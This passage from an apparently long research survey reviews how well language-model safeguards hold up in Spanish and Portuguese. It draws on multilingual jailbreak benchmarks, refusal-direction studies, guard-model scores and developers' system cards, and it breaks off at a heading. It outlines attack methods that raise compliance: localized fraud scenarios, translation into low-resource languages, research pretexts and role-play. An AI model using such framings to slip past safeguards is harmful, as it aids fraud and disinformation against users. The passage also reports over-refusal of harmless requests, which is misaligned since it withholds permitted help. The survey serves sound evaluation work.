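| Korean | 29.1% | 38.2% | 9.1 |
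| Japanese | 25.9% | 33.8% | 7.9 |
| Thai | 36.0% | 47.8% | 11.8 |
| Khmer | 51.6% | 60.1% | 8.5 |

The average increase was 9.3 percentage points, and the rate rose in all 16 combinations of model and language. Gemma had the lowest rate on translated prompts in every language but the largest average increase, about 15 points. On localized prompts, Qwen was safer than Gemma in Korean and Thai, so a company in Seoul or Bangkok that chose between the two using the translated test would have picked the less safe model.

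Results for individual types of harm are less consistent. For illegal activities, probably the category closest to payment fraud, localization raised the attack success rate by 21.3 points in Korean and 6.1 in Thai, but lowered it by 1.5 in Japanese and 9.2 in Khmer. If the 500 prompts are spread evenly over the 12 categories, each category has only about 40 per language, so some of this variation is probably chance. For privacy violations, localization raised the success rate by 10 to 15 points in all four languages.

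The paired prompts don't show that cultural context caused the whole increase. Choi, Lim and Kim attribute all of it to context because each pair starts from the same English request, but filling a template with details from the news also makes the request more specific. An English request with equally specific American details might succeed more often too. Separating the two effects would require a third set of prompts with such details.

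*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the data company Scale AI and South Korea's AI Safety Institute, found the opposite in Korean. To vary language and setting separately, the team prepared four versions of each of 670 jailbreak prompts that mention particular people, places or institutions: in English or Korean, with an American or a Korean setting. For example, Groom Lake, a US military test site, becomes the Anheung test site. Another 565 prompts had no national setting and were only translated. The prompts cover weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information.

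The team scored how harmful each answer was from 0 to 100. Each prompt comes with up to seven yes/no questions about what the answer gives away, weighted 1, 2 or 3 by severity. A refusal scores zero. If a prompt had three questions with weights 1, 2 and 3, and an answer got a yes on only the first two, it would score (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 3), or 50 out of 100.

Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scores averaged about 10 points lower in Korean than in English, and about 4 points lower with a Korean setting than with an American one. With English prompts, all 14 models scored lower with the Korean setting.

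Part of this is explained by how the team developed its prompts. Red-teamers had refined the jailbreaks against American models, and Lee and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks relying on English wording and American details stop working once they are translated and the names are changed. To check, they cut every prompt down to a direct request of one or two sentences. The average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points, but its direction varied by model. Five commercial models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. Five open-weight models, including Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2, complied 6 points more often in Korean.

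Lower scores in Korean are only partly good news, because the models also refused more harmless requests in that language, in some cases about twice as many. The lower scores may also partly reflect missing knowledge, since a model with little information about a Korean test site cannot reveal much about it.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Lee's team swapped names and kept the plot, while Choi, Lim and Kim used local news to reshape the scenario. Lee's team also relied on elaborate jailbreaks and tested mostly larger models.

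For Latin America, the direction of the 9.3-point result is more likely to hold than its size. A small open-weight model's safety training probably includes few Honduran or Chilean frauds, just as it includes few Thai ones, so localized requests should get past the model somewhat more often than translated ones. Having much more digital text than Khmer may not help Spanish and Portuguese much, because the increase was almost as large in Japanese, which also has plenty. Judging by the Korean scores, the leading commercial models may show no increase at all. Unlike most of the four Asian languages, Spanish is shared by some twenty countries, each with its own tax agency, identity documents and slang, so a test localized for Mexico would still be partly foreign in Chile.

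### Results for Spain

*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,500 test cases for ten country-language pairs. It reports results for ten leading general-purpose models and 27 models built for particular countries. The ten countries include Spain but none in Latin America.

Each country has 450 jailbreak prompts and 100 scenarios about cultural taboos. Half the types of harm in the jailbreak prompts, such as voice phishing and election disinformation, are the same for every country, and the other half are country-specific. An AI model found the country-specific types by searching the web, and two native speakers per country chose among them. Spain's list includes Galician drug clans, smuggling through Ceuta and Melilla, and praise for the Basque terrorist group ETA. Latin Americans appear on it as targets of prejudice.

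The table gives the attack success rates for the ten general-purpose models in the United States and Spain.

| Model | United States, in English | Spain, in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.3% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.1% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% |
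| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 7.1% | 19.6% |
| Average | 34.5% | 48.3% |

Only the United Arab Emirates and South Korea had higher averages than Spain, and the United States had the lowest. Grok accounts for about a third of the difference between Spain and the United States. Without it, Spain would average 48.3% and the United States 38.0%.

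As with MiJaBench, the prompts in the two languages are not translations of each other, so language may not explain the whole difference. An automated attacker wrote the jailbreaks and may have written more effective ones in Spanish. The team kept only jailbreaks that had already worked on GPT-4.1, GPT-5-nano or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which probably inflates the rates, perhaps most for other models from OpenAI and Google. Weaker general ability in Spanish doesn't explain much of the difference, since the ten models averaged 87.7% on a knowledge test in Spanish and 89.2% in English.

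Comparing the two halves of the harm list within each country avoids much of this problem. Averaged over all ten countries, prompts about country-specific harms succeeded 45.3% of the time and prompts about shared harms 44.2%, so models seem to recognize country-specific harms almost as well as shared ones. However, the prompts about shared harms also included local details, such as the names of banks and messaging apps. Plain translations without these details might have given a different result.

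Choi and colleagues also separated real refusals from failures to understand. Their LLM judge, GPT-5.2, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains harmful information or gives partial or indirect guidance. Of the remaining answers, those that recognize the request and decline it count as real refusals, while irrelevant or incoherent ones count as "neutral safe". Human annotators agreed with the judge about whether the attack had succeeded on 82.9% of 700 answers, a sample that included answers from Spain.

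The distinction hardly affects the ten leading models, which almost never gave irrelevant answers, but it matters for smaller ones. Iberian-7B, a model built for the languages of Spain, gave harmful answers to 32.9% of the Spanish jailbreaks, a lower rate than GPT-5.4's. But it gave irrelevant or incoherent answers to another 27.1% and refused only 40.0%. Two other Spanish models, RigoChat 7B and ALIA 40B, gave irrelevant answers at most 2% of the time. A Latin American government that builds a small national model could easily mistake irrelevant or incoherent answers for a sign of safety, and the model might give harmful answers to some of the same prompts as its Spanish improved.

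The cultural scenarios measure tact rather than resistance to misuse, but one result is relevant to disguised requests. The ten leading models recognized a local taboo 83.2% of the time when a user asked directly about something that would break it, but 49.9% when the same taboo was a minor detail in a longer request. The longer prompts may have made the task harder in other ways too. Still, a model may well know that the central bank's service is free and fail to use that knowledge when asked to polish the wording of a notice.

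### Prompts from Latin America

LatAm-RT, a red-teaming benchmark with 284 prompts in Spanish, is the closest thing to a localized test for the region. It covers four risk domains: fraud and exploitation, political and information harm, privacy and civic systems, and social harm and discrimination. LatAm-RT takes twelve scenarios based on English test sets such as HarmBench and rewrites them at three levels of localization. The first level is machine translation. The second uses neutral Latin American Spanish and refers to institutions in general terms. The third uses local words and names the institutions of Mexico, El Salvador, Costa Rica or Chile. For example, the tax agency is the SAT in Mexico and the SII in Chile, and money is *feria* in Mexico and *pisto* in El Salvador.

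Each scenario has up to five framings, from a direct request to a claim that the user wants to protect himself. The makers dropped 46 of the 330 versions because rewriting had changed the intent.

Comparing the first and third levels would show how localization affects refusals in Spanish, and the second level would show whether one version for the whole region is good enough. But the public release contains no model results, only the prompts and ratings of their realism.

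Twelve native speakers, three from each country, rated the national prompts for natural language, accurate institutions and realism, giving them an average of 1.92 out of 2. Some of their comments caught mistakes that an outsider would miss. One Chilean wrote that people would say *sacar lucas*, roughly "get cash", where a prompt used the more formal verb *obtener*. Another pointed out that nobody can log in to ChileAtiende, a government services portal, without a national identity number, and rated the scenario less realistic. The same annotator noted that one election scenario had already happened. A rumor had spread, with doctored images, that people who disappeared under the dictatorship were on the electoral roll and could vote.

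Even with results, LatAm-RT would be a limited guide. Its 52 prompts for Chile come from eleven scenarios, three of them about fraud, and none of its prompts are in Portuguese. Every scenario comes from an English test set, so frauds with no American counterpart would be missing. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a survey of work in the region, found no Spanish safety benchmark on the scale of MiJaBench, the Brazilian collection of jailbreaks.

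Fake news is the one area where researchers have tested models on a large amount of Latin American material. *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) contains about 300,000 instructions to falsify real news articles from 34 countries and territories, including 9,300 instructions for Mexico, 9,100 for Brazil and 9,000 for Argentina. It does not include Spain, so all the Spanish-language material is Latin American.

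GPT-5 complied with 51.2% of the basic instructions, even though they told it to invent details that contradicted the article. When an added sentence openly called the task fake news, compliance fell to 10.2%. With jailbreaks, such as a claim that the text was for research, it rose to 75.3%. Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 were within four points of GPT-5 in all three conditions. Refusals seem to depend heavily on whether the user says the task is harmful.

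These rates are averages over all 34 places, so they don't show how well the safeguards work for Mexico, Brazil or Argentina. Kaneko and colleagues report that typical models defended less well against requests in English and about US topics than against others, although the fake stories in those cases also scored as less harmful. The articles date from 2020 and 2021. To limit the risk of publishing the data, the researchers left out politically unstable countries and those with special laws against fake news, which are probably among the places where a false story could do the most damage.

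### Stereotypes

A biased model answers an innocent question with a stereotype, whereas misuse requires a user who wants to do harm. Bias and misuse overlap in hate speech, because a model that can't identify a saying as demeaning may not detect a hateful request that relies on it.

*SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested leading commercial models with more than 4,000 Spanish prompts that draw on Latin American sayings and stereotypes about gender, race, class and national origin. Some prompts ask a question without giving enough information to answer it. For example, if a phone disappears from an office shared by a Chilean and a Venezuelan, and the model is asked who took it, the right answer is that nobody can tell. Other prompts supply the missing facts, to check that the model uses them. The score reflects both how often a model is wrong and whether its errors follow the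 stereotype. The pattern of bias varied between models, and techniques tuned to reduce bias in English did not transfer well to Spanish.

*Adaptive Data Collection for Latin-American Community-sourced Evaluation of Stereotypes (LACES)* (Ivetta, Palombini and colleagues, 2026) presents 4,789 stereotypes for 15 countries, collected with communities across the region. The 83 participants wrote and checked the entries themselves. Methods for removing bias worked less well on this collection than on established collections, possibly because researchers had developed the methods with more familiar stereotypes in mind.

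Neither result shows that a model would help someone write propaganda against Venezuelan migrants. Refusals of direct requests transfer fairly well from English to Spanish, so the poor transfer of bias reduction is only weak evidence about misuse. But testers could turn the stereotypes into localized hate speech prompts, much as MiJaBench did with hateful statements in Portuguese.

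## Why does safety training carry over only partly, and what repairs it?

Models seem to learn refusal largely as a single behavior shared across the languages they know well, which would explain why most of them refuse direct requests in Spanish about as often as in English. Their ability to recognize harm carries over less reliably. Safety training in several languages narrows the gap with a modest amount of computing, but it often makes models refuse more harmless requests. Some guard models cover Spanish and Portuguese, though the main test of their quality consists largely of text translated from English.

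When safeguards are weaker in one language than in another, there are four likely causes, which a tester can tell apart by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few non-English examples in safety training | Add Spanish examples of harms the model already refuses in English | Refusals rise in Spanish, while understanding of Spanish stays the same |
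| Weaker comprehension | Give the model harmless tasks in the same language | It does badly on these too, and many answers are irrelevant |
| A filter trained on English | Send the same requests with the filter off | The gap between the languages shrinks |
| A harm missing from the training data | Ask for the fake Pix notice in English | The model fails in English too |

Outsiders can seldom run the first or third test on a commercial model, because they can't retrain it or switch off its filters.

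### How much of refusal is shared between languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the answer inside open-weight models, which represent each prompt as long lists of numbers. They averaged these numbers over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that the model's refusals depend on. They repeated this with translated prompts in 14 languages, including Spanish but not Portuguese.

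The direction found with English prompts also controlled refusals in the other languages. When the researchers strengthened it, models refused nearly every harmful request in most languages, and directions found with German or Thai prompts worked about as well. Failure rates on 572 direct requests were close in Spanish and English: 2.4% in Spanish and 1.9% in English for Llama 3.1 8B, 8.7% and 9.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, and 2.6% and 0.4% for Gemma 2 9B. Only the Gemma difference is too large to attribute to chance.

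However, the models separated harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. On a scale where 1 means two distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones, Llama scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.23 in Chinese. Wang and colleagues think this is why some harmful requests get through after translation. It can't be the whole explanation, because Llama scored 0.32 in Yoruba, a West African language, which is higher than its German score. Yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

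The shared mechanism also has limits. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Strengthening the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. These figures count every answer that isn't a refusal, and some may be useless to a criminal. Still, they suggest that refusals carry over only between languages the model knows reasonably well. Spanish and Portuguese almost certainly qualify, but Quechua and Guaraní may not.

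### Too few examples in other languages

Even developers who build a model for their own language may have little safety material in that language. *AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for European Portuguese in unusual detail. In the main stage of instruction training, safety examples made up about 0.7% of the text and came from two collections, one in English and one multilingual. The team added safety examples tailored to Portuguese culture only in a later stage.

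*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports an experiment close to the first test in the table. It used preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers to the same prompt. Training only in English did not make models safe in other European languages, even for the same categories of harm. Training in several languages improved safety without lowering scores on a general knowledge test.

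Repairing the gap may not require safety examples in the user's own language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) found that multilingual safety training helped languages absent from the training set almost as much as those in it. The problem may therefore be less a shortage of Spanish examples than a reliance on one language in safety training.

### Weaker comprehension

Poor comprehension can make a model either less safe or more safe. A model may miss the harm in a request it only half understands, but it may also understand too little to give useful help. Both effects appear in a Brazilian study from 2026. Da Silva and Westphall, in *Além da Distância Linguística*, sent translated direct requests in 13 languages to eight assistants specialized in Portuguese, Italian, Swedish or Bulgarian. Each language had one assistant with newer or better documented safety training (labelled "strong")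 and one without ("weak"). Llama 3.1 8B served as a reference. These are the percentages of harmful answers in four of the 13 languages:

| Model | Specialized in | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagui 7B (weak) | Portuguese | 98 | 92 | 85 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 (strong) | Portuguese | 1 | 5 | 4 | 36 |
| LLaMAntino-2 (weak) | Italian | 65 | 67 | 65 | 3 |
| LLaMAntino-3 ANITA (strong) | Italian | 1 | 9 | 8 | 41 |
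| GPT-SW3 (weak) | Swedish | 73 | 35 | 35 | 3 |
| AI Sweden Llama-3 (strong) | Swedish | 72 | 20 | 30 | 9 |
| BgGPT 7B (weak) | Bulgarian | 94 | 84 | 87 | 13 |
| BgGPT Gemma 9B (strong) | Bulgarian | 11 | 11 | 10 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (reference) | None | 3 | 10 | 6 | 39 |

Models that refuse few harmful requests in English or Portuguese rarely gave harmful answers in Swahili, probably because they don't know the language well enough. Sabiá-3, ANITA and the reference model refuse harmful requests well in the European languages but failed more than a third of the time in Swahili. They seem to know enough Swahili to answer but not enough to recognize the harm reliably. The Swahili translations were among the less reliable, so the exact rates are doubtful.

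Da Silva and Westphall tested whether linguistic distance or specialization better explains the failures. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and prompts, an increase of one standard deviation in a language's distance from the one a model specializes in lowered the odds of a harmful answer by 11%, and the same increase in specialization roughly tripled them. They had predicted the opposite of both results. But "specialization" here measures reading comprehension and consistency with the model's main language, not safety training. A poorly guarded model can do more harm in a language it reads well, which probably explains much of the result.

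The choice of model mattered far more than the language. In Portuguese, Sagui 7B gave harmful answers to 92.0% of the requests and Sabiá-3 to 5.4%. The study can't explain this difference, because the two models differ in base model, training data and probably size, and Sabiá-3 may also have a hidden filter.

The table also contains some of the few available figures for direct requests in Portuguese. With about 309 requests per language, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between Portuguese and English is roughly 2 to 7 percentage points for Sabiá-3 and 3 to 11 for Llama 3.1 8B. Simplício and colleagues found a similar failure rate for the same Llama model in European Portuguese (10.8%), although they used different requests and a judge that also counts "controversial" answers as failures. A small gap between Portuguese and English therefore seems likely, at least for some models.

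*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* reported in May 2026 that translating a single request into a low-resource language rarely gets past commercial models' safeguards. The researchers sent 47 requests in English and four African languages to seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Only DeepSeek's failure rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model failed least often in English, but the differences in harmful answers could be due to chance. Language had a clearer effect on how often models gave nonsensical or irrelevant answers.

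This is much better than Ivanova's 88% and 92% in Bashkir and Tajik. Commercial developers may train on more languages and add filters, while Ivanova tested only one open-weight model and counted every answer that wasn't a refusal. For speakers of Indigenous languages in Latin America, the risk may depend heavily on which model they or the people targeting them use, though none of these studies tested those languages.

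### Same failure rate, different causes

A failure rate alone cannot show whether a model is unsafe, a language is difficult or a few prompts are unusual. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations using item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to distinguish weak students from hard questions. The study tested 61 configurations of 16 commercial models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. The configurations differed mainly in how much randomness their settings allowed. Each one answered every prompt ten times in each language, producing 1.9 million responses, which GPT-5.2 judged.

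The method estimates four main parameters:

- θ (theta) is a model's general safety.
- β (beta) is how hard a prompt is to handle safely in English.
- γ (gamma) is the extra difficulty of a language across all prompts and models.
- τ (tau) is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, beyond what β and γ predict.

The probability of a safe answer is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

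where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Two further terms refine the estimate. δ (delta) adjusts for a model that is unusually safe or unsafe in one language, and α (alpha) measures how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero.

Suppose a model has θ = 3 and we give it ten prompts, each with β = 0. To keep things simple, let α = 1 and δ = 0. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(3), or about 95%, so the model fails about 5% of the time. Now consider two other languages:

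| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| γ, for every prompt | 1 | 0 |
| τ, for nine of the prompts | 0 | 0 |
| τ, for the tenth prompt | 0 | 4.2 |
| Failure rate on the nine prompts | 12% | 5% |
| Failure rate on the tenth prompt | 12% | 77% |
| Average failure rate | 12% | 12% |

An ordinary test would report 12% for both languages. In language A, the developer needs to improve safety generally, while in language B it needs to find the tenth prompt, which might involve a local fraud, a slang term or a bad translation. Testing many models helps separate the effect of the language, which all the models share (γ), from effects that appear in only one model (δ).

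The ten languages include neither Spanish nor Portuguese. The closest is Italian. In Italian and six other languages, 17% to 27% of prompts were harder than in English, after accounting for each language's general effect. The share was 34% in Swahili and 44% in Javanese.

Contrary to what Zhang and colleagues expected, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Excluding answers that showed the model hadn't understood changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so poor comprehension doesn't explain this. A shortage of non-English training examples doesn't explain it either, since that should make English the safest language. Llama 70B also did worse in English than in Spanish on direct requests and may be a similar case.

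Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. One prompt about stealing a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 highest values, was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about how to warm up a car. The test may also overstate failures in every language, because GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 English prompts as harmless or nearly so.

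### English filters and missing harms

The clearest example of an English-centered filter is still the word list for AI tutors, which missed most attacks in Brazilian Portuguese. Trained guard models can have the same weakness. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, found that every family of guard models it evaluated scored highest in English.

Llama Guard 3, a widely used filter from Meta, also misses many harmful requests in multilingual tests. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that the filter caught 58% of them in one test and 29% in another, although about 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful. A developer who looked only at false alarms would think the filter worked well. These figures don't prove that language caused the misses, since a filter can miss harmful requests in English too.

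Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence on harms missing from the training data. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali examined 30 prompts that were perfectly translated but had extreme values of τ. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to the FBI or a phrase that sounded less threatening in their language. The sample is small, and a mismatch in an American prompt differs from a Latin American fraud that never entered the training data. The localized tests in Asia are more direct evidence, but nobody has yet run the simplest check, asking a model for the same Latin American fraud in English and in Spanish or Portuguese.

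### Safety training in several languages

Preference training is the best documented repair for Portuguese. It cut AMALIA's failure rate from 1.9% to 0.8% on a Portuguese version of AdvBench, and by more than half on two smaller tests. The rates were already low, so the improvement amounts to a handful of answers per test.

The whole preference stage, which also covered mathematics and general skills, took 12 hours on 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 768 chip-hours. That was only 3% of the computing time for the training described in the report, and it would cost about $2,300 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Collecting examples and paying people to check them probably costs more.

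Simplício and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal, which matters because *How I Aligned Your Model* found that multilingual safety training often raises it. In that study, training models on examples of good answers sharply reduced attack success but raised over-refusal and reduced some of the models' mathematical ability. A second round of preference training on each model's own answers removed the added over-refusal in the Apertus model but only part of it in others. By contrast, the training in *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) targeted the parts of a model that handle safety across languages and did not cause excessive refusals.

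Brito and colleagues used preference training to test whether a model can learn to protect groups it has seen no examples about. They used Llama 3.2 1B's own hateful answers to MiJaBench prompts as the worse answers and Gemini's refusals as the better ones, leaving out every prompt about Native Americans. On about 2,000 of the omitted prompts, the model's defense rate rose from 0.32 to 0.73 after training. In a second experiment, they left out attacks that present hate speech as a logical exercise, and the defense rate against those attacks rose from 0.06 to 0.39.

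This suggests a developer doesn't need examples about every group or trick, which would help with local harms missing from the training data. But MiJaBench has no harmless prompts, so the model may have learned to refuse more often in general, even when a request is harmless. The gain was also probably in English, because the starting rate of 0.32 matches the model's English score for Native Americans, while its average defense rate in Portuguese was already 0.64.

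Adapting a model to a local language without safety examples may even weaken its safeguards. Gervasio, a version of Llama 3.1 8B tuned for European Portuguese, failed slightly more often than the original in all three of Simplício and colleagues' safety tests. On AdvBench, it failed 12.9% of the time, versus 10.8% for the original. Each difference could be due to chance, but a Latin American government that tunes an open-weight model should retest its safety afterwards.

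### Guard models for Spanish and Portuguese

A company that can't retrain its chatbot can still add a better filter. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists 11 strong multilingual guard models, ten of them free to download. One of these, PolyGuard, was trained on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages, according to *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026).

Most comparisons use PolyGuardPrompts, a test that includes Spanish and Portuguese. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. *PGuard* (2026), a comparison from November, reports a best score of 0.869 for users' requests and 0.793 for models' answers. If a guard scoring 0.869 had equal rates of missed harmful requests and false alarms, it would miss about 13 in 100 harmful requests, and about 13 in 100 of its alarms would be false. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.723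 on requests in the SingGuard comparison.

PolyGuard has the top score for requests, but its developers also made the test, which may favor it. The scores are averages, so they don't show how well a guard works in Spanish or Portuguese. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) explains that PolyGuardPrompts is mostly translated English data, with some real multilingual conversations. A guard could do well on it and still miss local slang.

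A guard model has to run on every message, so its size matters. HaloGuard has 0.8 billion parameters but scored 0.861 on the same test, close to the scores of models about ten times larger. The false alarm rate matters too, because at ChatGPT's volume in Brazil, a guard that wrongly blocked 0.1% of messages would stop about 215,000 a day.

Filters for images are less mature. On a multilingual test of requests that combine text and images, the best filter in the PGuard comparison scored 0.788 and Llama Guard 4 scored 0.509. This weakness is serious in Latin America, where people often send chatbots pictures and screenshots.

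### Translating before filtering

A developer can also translate each message into English and run an English filter on the translation, which requires no new training data. There seems to be no published test of how well this works for Spanish or Portuguese.

The closest evidence comes from *Command A* (2025), for which the AI company Cohere tested a model using an LLM judge to label its answers in several languages. The judge did better with an English translation for some languages and with the original for others, so Cohere used whichever worked best for each language. A live filter would probably need the same choice made for each language.

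Da Silva and Westphall warn against relying on translation alone because it can change the meaning. Machine translation into English is good for standard Spanish and Portuguese but is probably weakest on the slang that fraudsters use. If *laranja*, slang for a money mule, becomes "orange", the English filter will miss it. Checking both the original and the translation would catch some of these cases, but would require two checks for every message and probably produce more false alarms.

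## What do AI developers test and disclose for these languages?

The harmful-request tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 cover seven languages, but not Spanish or Portuguese. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does not name the languages used in its harmful-content and jailbreak tests. Both companies test general knowledge in many more languages, and OpenAI has published separate scores for Spanish and Portuguese. A bank in Bogotá can therefore learn more about how well a model answers exam questions in Spanish than about how reliably it refuses to help with fraud.

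Developers may test more than they disclose, but a buyer can only use what they publish. Anthropic could run Spanish tests and leave them out of its system cards. OpenAI's tests probably include plenty of Spanish and Portuguese, because some of them come from real conversations.

### What four developers have published

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safety tests. The table compares the two cards above with two older documents, Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

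| Model and date | Languages of the harmful-request tests | Results by language | Spanish or Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Russian | No, one pooled rate | Neither |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Not named | No | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Several, not named | No, one pooled figure | Unknown |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Thai | Yes | Both |

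Meta's document is the oldest and the most useful for a Latin American reader. It charts how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests in each language, with and without the Llama Guard filter. Meta's example shows that a large developer can publish both kinds of error by language. Google gave only the change from its previous model, so a reader can't work out the failure rate in any language. Both companies have since released newer models.

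Anthropic's list of seven languages omits Spanish, which has more native speakers than any language on the list except Mandarin, and Portuguese, which has more than French, Korean or Russian. Five of the seven use a non-Latin script, so Anthropic may have chosen them for variety rather than number of speakers. French is the closest relative of Spanish and Portuguese on the list, so a good score in French would be some evidence about both, but Anthropic doesn't report French separately.

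According to *Section 8*, a summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested the same seven languages and found minimal differences between them. The overlap suggests that Anthropic uses a standing list of languages. The minimal differences are reassuring, and they fit the result from Ford and colleagues, who found Claude Sonnet 4.5 about equally resistant to jailbreaks in English and Mexican Spanish.

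System cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and the new version has its own system card, which Mowshowitz reviewed two days later (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What a pooled rate can hide

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and reported the "harmless response rate", which is the same as a defense rate. It measured over-refusal with a matching set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The table converts the harmless response rate into a failure rate, so lower is better in every column. The API lets other companies build Claude into their own products, and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer chatbot.

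| Model | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, claude.ai | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

All these rates combine the seven languages. If each language has the same number of prompts, Fable 5.1 could fail 4% of the time in six languages and 13.3% in the seventh and still average 5.33%. The published margin of error, ±0.73 points, wouldn't show this gap because it measures only the uncertainty of the average.

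A pooled rate of zero is much more informative, because it means the rate is zero in every language tested. If Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests on the API, it refused none in Hindi or Korean. The test didn't include Spanish or Portuguese, but a model that doesn't over-refuse in any of seven quite different languages probably rarely does so in Spanish.

Anthropic probably has enough data to break down the failure rate by language. If the margin on the claude.ai result (0.08 percentage points) is an ordinary 95% interval, the test used roughly 0.0047 × 0.9953 / (0.0008 / 1.96)², or about 28,000 answers. That is some 4,000 per language, enough to have a good chance of noticing if the failure rate in one language were twice that in another. The real number could be quite different, since prompts may be repeated and Anthropic may calculate its margins differently.

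Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about eleven times as often on the API as on claude.ai. The API test used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation. On claude.ai, Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions. A Brazilian company that builds a chatbot on the API has to write its own safety instructions, and it can't tell from the card whether such instructions work as well when the customer writes in Portuguese.

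The 5.33% figure also overstates the danger somewhat. Most of the increase over Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then add practical detail. In one case, it declined to name an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's strict grading counted many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use.

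### Longer conversations and American details

Anthropic also tests whether a user can get the model to assist with misuse by persisting. Its policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 then plays the user. The newest set of tests covers influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. Some involve creating networks of fictitious citizens, profiling dissidents or adapting a government's narrative for a new audience. The simulated user reveals the deception gradually, and partial help counts as a failure.

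The card doesn't list the languages of these conversations. A model writes the user's side, so Anthropic could run the same scenarios in Mexican Spanish without translating fixed prompts. Native speakers would still have to check that the simulated user sounded Mexican.

Reviewers found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes loosened limits it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise. In the academic tests, role-play attacks worked less well in Mexican Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese than in English, so this weakness may be smaller in the region's languages, but nobody has published a test of this on Fable 5.1.

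A separate test covers elections, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests based on patterns in real use. The model answered 99.67% of the harmful requests safely on the API and refused none of the harmless ones. In 90% of the longer conversations about elections, it behaved appropriately from start to finish. These are good results, but the card doesn't list the languages or countries tested, and a false rumor about Chile's electoral roll is quite different from one about an American polling place.

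Some of the safeguards and tests are designed around the United States. The system prompt on claude.ai directs Claude to refer users who show signs of an eating disorder to the helpline of the National Alliance for Eating Disorders, a US organization. The model may well suggest a local service to a user in Lima, but the card doesn't report any check of this. Anthropic measures bias with BBQ, an English test built around American stereotypes. The model answered all of its ambiguous questions correctly. *SESGO* uses similar questions with Latin American stereotypes, so it would be more relevant to the region.

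### Samples of real conversations

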